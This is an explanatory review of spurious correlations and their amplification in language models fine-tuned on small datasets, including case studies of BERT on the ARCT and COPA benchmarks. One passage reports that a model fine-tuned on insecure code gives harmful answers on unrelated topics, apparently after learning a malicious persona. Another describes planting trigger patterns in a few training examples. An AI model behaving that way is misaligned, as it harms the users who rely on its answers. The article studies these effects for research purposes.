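# Spurious correlations in language models fine-tuned on small datasets, and why they are amplified

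## What spurious correlations and their amplification are

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. For example, critics like many of Steven Spielberg's films, so his name appears mostly in positive reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a basic classifier to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it gave "Spielberg" a positive weight, as it did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Because the name itself doesn't express an opinion, the classifier may label a negative review of a bad Spielberg film as positive. In the same classifier, "Seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, was a stronger sign of a negative review than "failure".

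Language models also learn such links, and sometimes rely on them more than the data justify. Researchers call this amplification, though they use the word for several different things.

Training a language model for a task such as sorting reviews takes two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of this research, learnt from about 16 gigabytes of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for one task, where every example has a label, the answer the model should give (here "positive" or "negative"). Few-shot fine-tuning uses only a handful to a few hundred labelled examples. Some developers update all the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes those parameters and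 trains small added matrices. A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including exceptions, and modern language models nearly always are.

Each fine-tuning update moves the model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the error on the training examples. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that these updates cannot separate the part of the training signal that makes up the task from the part that merely accompanies it. If "Spielberg" helps predict the label, fine-tuning can lead the model to use it.

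A cue is a feature that has a spurious correlation with the label, and a core feature is one that determines the label. Wang and Culotta tell them apart by comparing sentences that are much the same except for one word and checking whether the label changes. They matched a positive sentence containing "under the direction of Spielberg" with one that had "Kevin" in place of "Spielberg", and it was also positive. They also matched a sentence containing "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with one containing "it's rare to see a movie that", and these had different labels. So "refreshing" looks like a core feature and "Spielberg" like a cue.

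A spurious cue can be a writing style as well as a single word. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of beer reviews in which professional critics write formally and score harshly, so formal prose becomes a sign of a low rating. The problem also occurs outside text classification. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data in which certain family names were correlated with personal attributes. As the correlation grew stronger, models made more errors that matched the attribute linked to the name, and made them with high confidence.

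### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held out from the same dataset. Those examples contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, in about the same proportions, so a model that relies on "Spielberg" will usually still predict the right label. Counterexamples, such as a negative review of a Spielberg film, could expose this reliance because the cue points to the wrong label. They are by definition the minority, and some papers call them minority examples.

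Wang and Culotta showed that the overall score can be badly misleading. They removed suspect words from their classifier a few at a time, starting with those most likely to be cues, and measured performance separately on examples where the cue helps and on counterexamples. Performance fell by about 20% on the examples where the cue helps, but on counterexamples it rose by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for reviews of Kindle books. The combined score gradually fell because counterexamples were in the minority, so a developer who tracked only that score would have put the cues back in.

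Accuracy on test examples built so that the cue no longer predicts the label is called robust accuracy, and it can be much lower than accuracy on ordinary test data. Zhou and colleagues took short texts labelled with one of four emotions and inserted the word "honestly" in none of the neutral texts, a third of those labelled amusement, two thirds of those labelled joy, and all of those labelled excitement. After fine-tuning on these texts, BERT was right 91.4% of the time on test data with the same pattern, but only 20.3% of the time when the pattern was reversed, which is worse than guessing among the four labels. A full reversal is a harsh version of the test because the cue then points towards the wrong label.

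Some datasets contain no counterexamples to a spurious correlation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. The rule "positive if it mentions ambiance" classifies every training example correctly, so the training data do not favour a rule based on the rest of the review. Only a separate test set of 4,279 counterexamples can show which rule a model has learnt.

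The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a correlation because it exists in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this alone does not establish whether BERT relies on "never". To find out, they had another language model edit each example to remove the cue without changing the relation between the sentences, then measured how far the fine-tuned model's probability for the associated label dropped.

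BERT relied on nine of the ten cues that passed their statistical checks. RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text, relied on six. One cue with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither model. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit that removes a cue may also change other things, and often removes several cues at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

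### Three senses of amplification

*Amplification in rates* means that a model's predictions link cue and label more strongly than the training data do. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall et al., 2022) defines it as making certain predictions for a group at a higher rate than the training statistics would suggest. If 80 of every 100 reviews naming Spielberg are positive, a classifier that reads each review correctly will call 80 of them positive, and there is no amplification. A classifier that looks only at the name and picks the likelier label each time will call all 100 positive. Amplification is measured by comparing how often the model predicts the label for new examples with the cue, drawn from the same source, with how often the label accompanies the cue in the training data.

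A pre-trained or larger model shows *stronger reliance* on a cue when it draws more of its accuracy from that cue than a simpler model trained on the same data. Establishing this requires at least two models, the same training set, and a test that separates the cue from the core feature, using either counterexamples or edits of the kind Ravuru and Srivastava used.

*Spread* means that an association learnt from narrow data changes the model's behaviour on inputs unlike any it was fine-tuned on. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code gives harmful answers to questions about ethics or personal advice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as a spurious correlation too. They argue that a malicious persona accompanied the code in every example, and that the model learnt the persona along with the task. To show spread, researchers need to ask the model questions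 on unrelated topics, compare its answers with those it gave before fine-tuning, and ideally run a control that keeps the task but changes what accompanies it. One such control gave the same insecure code an educational purpose, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

A model can rely on a cue without amplifying the rate at which it appears with a label. In the restaurant data, every mention of ambiance goes with a positive label, and Hall and colleagues note that a correlation already at its maximum cannot get stronger. A model trained on those reviews may still base its predictions entirely on that cue.

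*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses "amplification" in a fourth sense. It compares one model trained on two groups of data together with two models, each trained on one group alone. It calls bias amplified when the gap in error between the groups is larger for the joint model than for the separate models. This can happen even when the data contain no spurious correlation.

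### Measuring amplification in rates

The usual starting point is a measure from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who worked with models that describe photographs. Their models predicted both what was happening in a picture and whether the person doing it was a man or a woman. For an activity and a gender, the bias score b is a simple share:

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

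where c counts how often the two occur together. In the training data women were about 67% of the people cooking. In the model's predictions on new pictures they were 84%. The amplification for this activity is therefore about 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. (The abstract speaks of "over 33%" and 68%, but those figures are the gaps between women's and men's shares, 67 minus 33 and 84 minus 16.)

Zhao and colleagues calculate the same difference for the majority gender in the training data for each activity, then average the results. The mean was 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.072 across those already skewed beyond 70%. Only about 46% of activities showed any amplification, but some individual shifts were large. For example, men were 40% of the people serving in the training data and 12% in the predictions.

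Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure, the most important being that it does not distinguish the direction of amplification. In a second set of photographs that Zhao and colleagues used, men were 70% of the people shown with keyboards, but 83% in the model's predictions. The presence of a man may have made the model more likely to predict a keyboard, or the presence of a keyboard may have made it more likely to predict a man. The measure gives the same number in both cases because it depends only on which predictions occur together.

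Wang and Russakovsky separated errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender by conditioning on what was actually in the picture. The model reported keyboards in 0.20% of pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. It reported men in 78% of pictures with keyboards, when the true figure was 70%. The amplification therefore came from predicting gender from the object, and fixing the keyboard detector would not have addressed it.

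The measure can also get the sign wrong. The photographs contained about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men were 56% of the people shown with ovens. The measure therefore counts ovens as linked to men, although men appear with them less often than their numbers would predict. Part of the headline result also depended on the model's threshold for choosing between "man" and "woman". The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of pictures, when the true share was 71.2%. Once Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold to match the true share, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A miscalibrated threshold can therefore produce nearly all of a measured effect, though this does not show that the original models were harmless.

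Their replacement measures each direction separately. From cue to label, it subtracts the true probability of the label when the cue is present from the probability that the model predicts the label when the cue is present. The sign flips if the cue and label occur together less often than they would by chance. The cue-to-label direction is normally the one that matters for a text classifier, because the cue is in the input and the model does not have to predict it.

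Even the better measure has two limitations. A score of zero means only that the model reproduces the skew in the data, which may itself be the problem. Scores also vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, even when accuracy barely changes. Wang and Russakovsky therefore ask for confidence intervals, which 23 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed reported.

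### Does pre-training protect a model or expose it?

Published results on pre-training are mixed. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pre-trained models can be more robust to misleading cues than models trained from scratch, because they generalise from a small number of counterexamples in the training data. Most of this advantage disappears when counterexamples become too scarce.

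Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, reached a less favourable conclusion about pre-training from image models. They argue that it helps a model with inputs unlike its training data, such as photographs taken at night when the training set has only daytime ones, but not with biases in the training set, such as when 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. Their reasoning comes from a simple linear classifier. The initial weights from pre-training persist only in directions in which the training data do not vary. The training data alone determine the rest, including the weight on any cue that varies in the training set.

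Tu and colleagues appear to contradict this, since they say that pre-training helps with rare patterns in the training data but does not enable extrapolation to unseen ones. The disagreement is partly due to different measures. Tu and colleagues report plain robust accuracy, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only the improvement beyond what a model's higher ordinary accuracy would predict. A pre-trained model that improves on everything, including counterexamples, may therefore show no gain on the second measure.

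Some evidence also suggests that more capable models are better at finding cues. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to exploit shortcuts placed in a prompt's examples, even a shortcut that appeared only once. Those models were not fine-tuned, so the result applies to fine-tuning only by analogy. In fine-tuning experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Llama models generally lost less performance than the far smaller BERT when the cue reversed. But on beer reviews where the rating for taste tracked the rating for aroma, the newer Llama 3's score fell by 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of the older Llama 2, a model of similar size, fell by 0.025. They suggest that better pre-training may help a model notice subtle features, including subtle cues, but the two Llama models differ in too many ways for this comparison to confirm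 that.

Ravuru and Srivastava found both patterns. On sentence pairs built to defeat the word-overlap cue, RoBERTa scored about 74% and BERT about 52%. The order reversed on a dataset of online comments, where the cue is a mention of a demographic group and the label is "toxic". On the combination of group and label with the lowest accuracy, RoBERTa scored 55.7% and BERT 59.0%. RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, depended less on word overlap but, if anything, slightly more on mentions of a group. One possible reason for the second result is that people so often direct abuse at these groups online that models learn to link the groups' names with abuse during pre-training. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test this.

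## How small labelled datasets come to link words with labels

A word can appear disproportionately often with one label in a training set by chance or because of how people collected the data. Skew due to chance shrinks as the word occurs more often. Skew due to collection comes from who wrote the texts, where they came from and when, and collecting more data in the same way does not remove it.

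### Chance skew

In a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a name that has nothing to do with the verdict is equally likely to appear in either kind. If the name appears in five reviews, all five are positive with probability (1/2)^5 = 1/32 and all five are negative with the same probability, so the name perfectly predicts one label with probability 1/16. Among 400 such names, about 25 will be perfect predictors by chance.

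For a name that occurs 20 times, the probability that every occurrence has the same label is 2 × (1/2)^20, or about 1 in 524,000, so 400 such names will almost certainly include no perfect predictors. Weaker skews become rarer more slowly as the number of occurrences grows. About 150 of the 400 names with five occurrences will have at least 80% of them under one label, compared with about 5 of the 400 names with 20 occurrences. The share of a word's occurrences under a given label has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of occurrences. That is 22 percentage points for 5 occurrences, 11 for 20 and 1.6 for 1,000.

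The less often a word occurs, the more likely it is to appear mostly with one label by chance. The size of the dataset matters only indirectly. Large datasets contain rare names too, but in a small dataset far more of the vocabulary is rare, and each word that predicts a label by accident appears in a larger share of the examples.

These accidents matter only if a model can learn from so few occurrences, and experiments on images suggest that neural networks can. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of at least 50,000 images. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. With a strong noise pattern, one to three marked training images were enough for the network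 to learn the link. Small patches were generally harder to learn. Accuracy on unmarked test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. A name in a review is a much subtler signal than noise spread over a whole image, so these counts don't apply directly to text.

### Collection skew

Paid workers write the sentences for many language datasets, and a few workers often write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of the questions. They fine-tuned BERT on questions from some writers and tested it on questions from others. For all five groups of unseen writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples and 380 writers,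 accuracy did not fall for some groups, and the largest drop was about 5 points.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions. They held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set, keeping the set's size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA but hardly at all on MNLI. Difficulty alone would not produce such a rise, so BERT had evidently learned the writers' habits along with the task.

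The source of the texts can have the same effect. Abusive posts make up at most about 3% of Twitter, so researchers usually collect examples by searching for words likely to accompany abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used set of 16,165 tweets collected this way. Many of the abusive ones were sexist remarks about women who commentate on football, so "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. A simple classifier trained on this set flagged 70% of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5% were abusive. A single account had also posted 99% of the tweets labelled racist, so a classifier could do well by recognising that author's favourite topics.

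The period when a dataset is collected matters because facts change. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of the question "who is the president of the U.S.?", which had a different answer in 2019 than in 2022. Collecting more questions from 2022 would only strengthen the link between this question and Joe Biden. Similarly, a news dataset from a single election campaign could link a candidate's name with a label.

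Replacing human writers with language models does not remove collection skew, and can make it worse. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the same instructions to three models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They then trained BERT to predict the label from the new sentence alone. Without the caption, BERT should do no better than guessing, which is right a third of the time. It reached 72% on the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences.

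The models' sentences were repetitive. GPT-4 often made a sentence false by moving people to a swimming pool, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs. The models' patterns also overlapped with those in human writing. BERT trained on the human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than on the human ones.

### Testing whether a word's skew is more than chance

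Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a model of how collection skew arises and a test for it. They start from the strong assumption that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, examples that contain a given word should split evenly between them. Even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. They accept that "amazing" usually goes with praise in real reviews, and that a classifier built only for accuracy should exploit this. They want such correlations removed because their aim is to find out whether a machine understands language.

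Suppose that someone collects examples from an imaginary pool in which the assumption holds. Whenever a certain word turns up with a negative label, the collector throws the example back with probability r and draws another. All the positive examples with the word survive, but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones do. The positive share among examples with the word is therefore

p(positive | word) = 1 / [1 + (1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r)

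This is one half if r = 0, two thirds if r = 0.5, and 1 if r = 1. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more data only brings the observed share closer to the wrong value. Gardner and colleagues claim only that many human biases have a similar result, not that annotators really work like this.

Their test asks whether a word's observed share is too far from the even split to be luck:

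z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share expected without bias (1/2 for two labels, 1/3 for three), and n is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ due to chance, so z is the number of standard deviations between p̂ and p₀.

Testing many words produces false alarms. At a significance level of 1%, about 280 of the 28,000 words in SNLI would fail the test by chance even if none were biased. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For SNLI, this raises the required z to about 5.

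Proebsting and Poliak's counts for part of SNLI show why frequency matters. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, which gives a z of about 45. "Consuming" occurs 10 times, 80% of them in sentences that follow from the caption, and its z is only 3.1. The shares are similar, but with only 10 occurrences the second could be luck. A ranking by share alone would also miss very common words, such as "for" and "to", that appear only slightly more often with one label. The test picks them up.

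In a small dataset, however, the test has little power. If r = 0.2, the word's share is about 56%, and it must occur about 2,000 times to reach a z of 5. When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words failed. A random sample has the same underlying skew as the whole, but the test can detect less of it. They instead take the drop as support for their result that larger datasets are more likely to contain such artifacts.

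The test cannot flag rare words. In a two-label dataset, a word that appears n times, always under the same label, has a z of √n, so it must appear at least 25 times to reach a threshold of 5. The 25 accidental predictors among the 400 names each have a z of about 2.2. The test correctly leaves them unflagged, since they are not evidence of biased collection, but a model can still learn to rely on them during fine-tuning.

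Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models learn the skews the test detects. They gave fine-tuned models single words as input and compared the 50 words that had the highest z for a label to the 50 that had the lowest. On SNLI, the predicted probability of the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. They suggest that the effect was smaller on RTE because the dataset is smaller. This is weak evidence that small datasets are safer, because they used different models for the two datasets and left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times.

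### Is every such correlation spurious?

Under this assumption, "refreshing" in a film review is as spurious as "Spielberg". Eisenstein (2022) disagrees in *Informativeness and Invariance*. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. But some reviewers could easily dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

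Eisenstein also shows that words can correlate with labels without any bias in the annotators. In a toy grammar, each sentence has a topic, a verb that may be negated and an adjective. All three are uncorrelated with the label only if reviewers like every topic equally and negate exactly half of both their positive and their negative sentences. Real text will almost never meet these conditions. A correlation is therefore not enough to make a word spurious, and deciding which words are spurious requires knowledge of the task.

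Some words fall between these cases. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features researchers call spurious do affect the label but don't determine it alone. Deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning, so a model that ignored "not" would make different errors from one that relied on the word alone.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that any word can mislead, but argue that balancing the data cannot solve the problem. They give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this requires balancing pairs of words as well, then longer combinations. But once every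 combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the model has nothing left to learn the task from. They leave open whether some level of balancing could remove the misleading correlations and still leave enough to learn from, and accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation.

They also doubt that full balancing is desirable. People leave most of what they mean unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that a person who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data without such regularities would have no defaults to use when the text is ambiguous. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default does harm.

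One of their alternatives is to replace large training sets with a few dozen examples, so that the model never sees most of the annotators' habits. They concede that a few examples may carry spurious correlations of their own. This is a serious concern if those examples are used to update the model's weights, because nearly every name in so small a set is rare and can easily appear mostly with one label by chance.

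### Correlations in the data and correlations a model uses

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a spurious correlation as a property of the model rather than the data: the model's dependence on some part of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. The analyst can detect it by changing that part and seeing whether the prediction changes. UNMASK, the method Ravuru and Srivastava used to find which cues BERT and RoBERTa rely on, automates both the search for correlations in a dataset and the edits that test a model.

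First, GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and generates surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any input. For MNLI it generated 625, of which 172 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed. A statistical test then keeps the patterns associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, and a ranking selects ten of them.

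The next step is to test the model on counterexamples, which contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. If the model predicts the usual label more often on these than on texts without the pattern, GPT-4o edits the pattern out. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. The model counts as using the pattern if the edits lower the usual label's probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

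On MNLI, word overlap had the largest effect. Removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered the model's probability for "implies" by 15 points. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability for "contradiction" by 8 points.

On two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test, although words like "superb" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels. They conclude that these words are part of what the task measures. However, the test could miss reliance on "superb", because an edited review has to stay positive and its remaining text still supports the same label.

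A large effect also does not prove that a feature is spurious. On the dataset of online comments, removing religious terms lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 43 points, but removing insults such as "idiot", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic, lowered it by 67. The edits can establish that a model uses a feature, but researchers still need the knowledge of the task that Eisenstein calls for to decide whether the model should use it.

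Rare cues are also hard to test in this way. Removing the MNLI pattern with the highest odds ratio ("always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second) lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7 points on average, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed the test. But only 27 distinct examples were available, too few to rule out chance, so the pattern was counted as unused by both models, and whether they use it is unknown. A name that occurs five times gives at most five training texts to edit. Yang and colleagues avoided this limit by adding their pattern to test images that lacked it, and a researcher can likewise insert a rare name into any number of new texts.

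## Two small reasoning tests and the word 'not'

One way to cancel a cue is to pair every example with a second one that has the same candidate answers but a changed context that makes the other answer correct. Each answer is then right once and wrong once, so the correct one can't be predicted from the words in the answers alone. In 2019 two research groups did this for small reasoning tests on which BERT had scored well. BERT's accuracy fell to chance on one test and hardly changed on the other.

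### An argument test that BERT seemed to pass

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues built 1,970 examples for a public competition, which they describe in *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018). *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) explains the task with an example about Google. The claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. One warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the other is that they all do.

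The claim follows if the first warrant is true, because people then have a real alternative. The second warrant makes the choice meaningless, so the same reason supports the opposite claim. In every example, the reason and the wrong warrant together imply that the claim is false.

The arguments come from readers' comments on New York Times debates, but paid workers wrote the warrants. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, explain that the workers wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to produce the correct one. Adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence, and Rodrigues and colleagues trace the dataset's best-known cue, the word "not", to this habit. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) found that "not" was also a cue in Cs-Ex, and the strongest one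 there. In that dataset, a model picks one of three explanations. RoBERTa chose correctly up to 85% of the time when it saw only the answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

To measure how useful a word is as a cue, Niven and Kao define three quantities. For a word k in a dataset of n examples:

applicability α(k) = number of examples in which k appears in exactly one of the two warrants

productivity π(k) = number of those examples in which the warrant with k is correct / α(k)

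coverage ξ(k) = α(k) / n

An example counts only if the word appears in exactly one of its two warrants, because otherwise the word cannot help to choose between them. Productivity is how often a model would be right on these examples if it always picked the warrant with the word. With two options, a productivity of 50% is no better than guessing. Coverage is the share of all examples in which the model could apply this rule.

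Over the whole dataset, "not" appears in only one of the warrants in about 1,260 examples (64% coverage), and that warrant is correct in about 770 of them (61% productivity). The cue is stronger in the 1,210 training examples, where coverage is 66% and productivity is 65%. The training figures give a z of about 8.5 on Gardner and colleagues' test, which is far too high for the skew to be due to chance.

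In the 444 test examples, however, the productivity of "not" is only 52%. Its coverage is 77%, so a model that picked the warrant with "not" and guessed on the remaining examples would score about 0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.50, or 51.5%. A much higher score must come from something else. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and highly productive ones in pairs such as "will not". They counted only single words and pairs, so there may also be subtler cues.

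They fine-tuned the large version of BERT 20 times with different random seeds. The best run produced the headline figure of 77.0% on the test set. People without training averaged 79.8%, and the winner of the 2018 competition scored 71.2%, the same as BERT's median. In five of the 20 runs, BERT failed to train, with accuracy close to chance on new examples and below 80% even on the training examples. BERT's developers had already reported such failures on small datasets. Including these five runs lowers the mean from 71.6% to 67.1%, so with so little data, a single run is weak evidence about a model.

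### What BERT could do without the argument

BERT scores each warrant together with the claim and the reason, then chooses the warrant with the higher score. A cue in a warrant can raise its score regardless of the argument. To measure how well BERT could do using cues alone, Niven and Kao trained and tested it on the warrants without the claim or the reason. The task is impossible without an argument for the warrant to complete, but BERT's best run still reached 71.2% accuracy.

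The best run scored 75.0% with the reason added to the warrants and 73.2% with the claim added instead. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% from warrants alone and conclude that cues explain the entire 77%. This sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of separate experiments. The median run scored lower with the reason (57.4%) or the claim (50.3%) added than with the warrants alone (67.5%).

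The score on warrants alone is better evidence, although word statistics may not explain all of it. In the Google example, the correct warrant is also true, so a model could use facts about search engines to choose it without seeing the argument. Niven and Kao do not separate this effect from the effect of word cues. Choosing a warrant because it is true would still be a shortcut, because the task is to find the assumption the argument needs, whether or not it is true.

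The comparison with simpler models is evidence that BERT relied more on spurious correlations. Niven and Kao trained two simpler models on the same warrants. One was a bag-of-vectors model, which represents a text by its words and ignores their order. The other was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. Their best runs scored 60.6% and 57.7%, respectively. BERT therefore scored over ten points higher than either model using warrants that should have been useless without an argument.

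BERT's stronger reliance was on the cues as a whole, and not necessarily on "not". Among the examples that each model found easy, "not" pointed to the answer less often for BERT than for the simpler models. Niven and Kao infer that BERT had learnt when to ignore "not" and use subtler combinations of words. They do not report how often BERT chose the warrant with "not", so these results are not evidence of amplification in rates.

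### Mirrored examples as a test

A model that can exploit cues without seeing the full argument might still use the argument when it is available. Niven and Kao tested this with mirrored examples, which are easy to write for ARCT because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim. They negated the claim and swapped the labels. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the reason stays the same, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

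They added a mirror image of every example to the validation and test sets, so that every word in the warrants had a productivity of exactly 50%. BERT, still trained on the original examples, scored 53.3% in its best run and 50.5% in its median run. Rodrigues and colleagues then reran six systems from the 2018 competition, none of which used BERT. The winner's score fell from 71.4% to 50.0%, and the others scored between 47% and 56%.

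A model that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both examples in a pair, and that answer is right for only one of them, so it scores exactly 50% on this test. A model can score higher only by changing its answer when the claim changes.

### A test on which BERT held up

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) tests knowledge of everyday causes and effects. Given that a man broke his toe, for instance, a model must decide whether the likelier cause is that he dropped a hammer on his foot or that he got a hole in his sock. There are 500 training examples and 500 test examples. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, looked for cues in the training set using Niven and Kao's measures. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do simple mental tasks but was responding to its handler's involuntary signals.)

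COPA's cues are weaker than ARCT's. The word "a" has a coverage of 21.2% and a productivity of 57.5%, while "was" has 11.0% and 61.8%. The word "the" is a cue for the wrong answer, since an alternative containing it is correct only 38.8% of the time. These words occur so rarely that chance could explain any one of the skews, none of which is much more than two standard deviations from an even split.

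However, some of COPA's skew helps on new examples, which chance skew in the training set would not do. RoBERTa scored 59.6% on the test set when trained only on the alternatives, without the sentence they are meant to explain. Kavumba and colleagues used this model to divide the test set, counting the 190 examples it got right in all three runs as having cues and the other 310 as having none.

They then wrote a mirrored version of each training example, in which the other answer is correct. In one original example, a stain came out of a shirt, and the more likely cause is that someone bleached the shirt, not that someone patched it. In the mirrored version, the shirt no longer has a hole, so "patched" is correct. This produced a balanced set of 1,000 training examples. They also trained on half of this set, to match the size of the original one. They always tested on the original test set.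 The table gives average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

| Model | Training data | All test examples | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original, 500 examples | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Balanced, 500 examples | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT | Balanced, 1,000 examples | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa | Original, 500 examples | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, 500 examples | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
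| RoBERTa | Balanced, 1,000 examples | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

After training on the original data, BERT scored 12 points higher on examples with cues than on those without. Training on balanced data of the same size reduced this gap to 4 points and lowered overall accuracy by only about 2 points. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT exploits cues when they are present but learns the task to some degree when they are not. However, balancing raised accuracy on examples without cues by less than a point, well within the variation between runs. Balancing the data without adding more mostly removed BERT's advantage on examples with cues and did little to help it learn the task.

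The examples without cues may be harder in themselves, which could explain some of the original gap. An older method that used only how often words occur together in a large body of text, with no training on COPA, scored 75.3% on the examples with cues and 69.0% on the rest. After training on the original data, RoBERTa had a similar gap of about 6 points, so it may have relied on the cues little or not at all.

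Further experiments suggest that BERT could do so well with 500 examples because pre-training had already supplied much of the knowledge that COPA tests. BERT's pre-training included guessing whether one sentence follows another, and this ability gave an accuracy of 65.0% with no training on COPA. When Kavumba and colleagues froze BERT's pre-trained weights and trained only a simple classifier on its output, accuracy was 71.7%. The frozen model's accuracy differed by 14 points between examples with and without cues, so a classifier could also learn the cues without any change to BERT itself.

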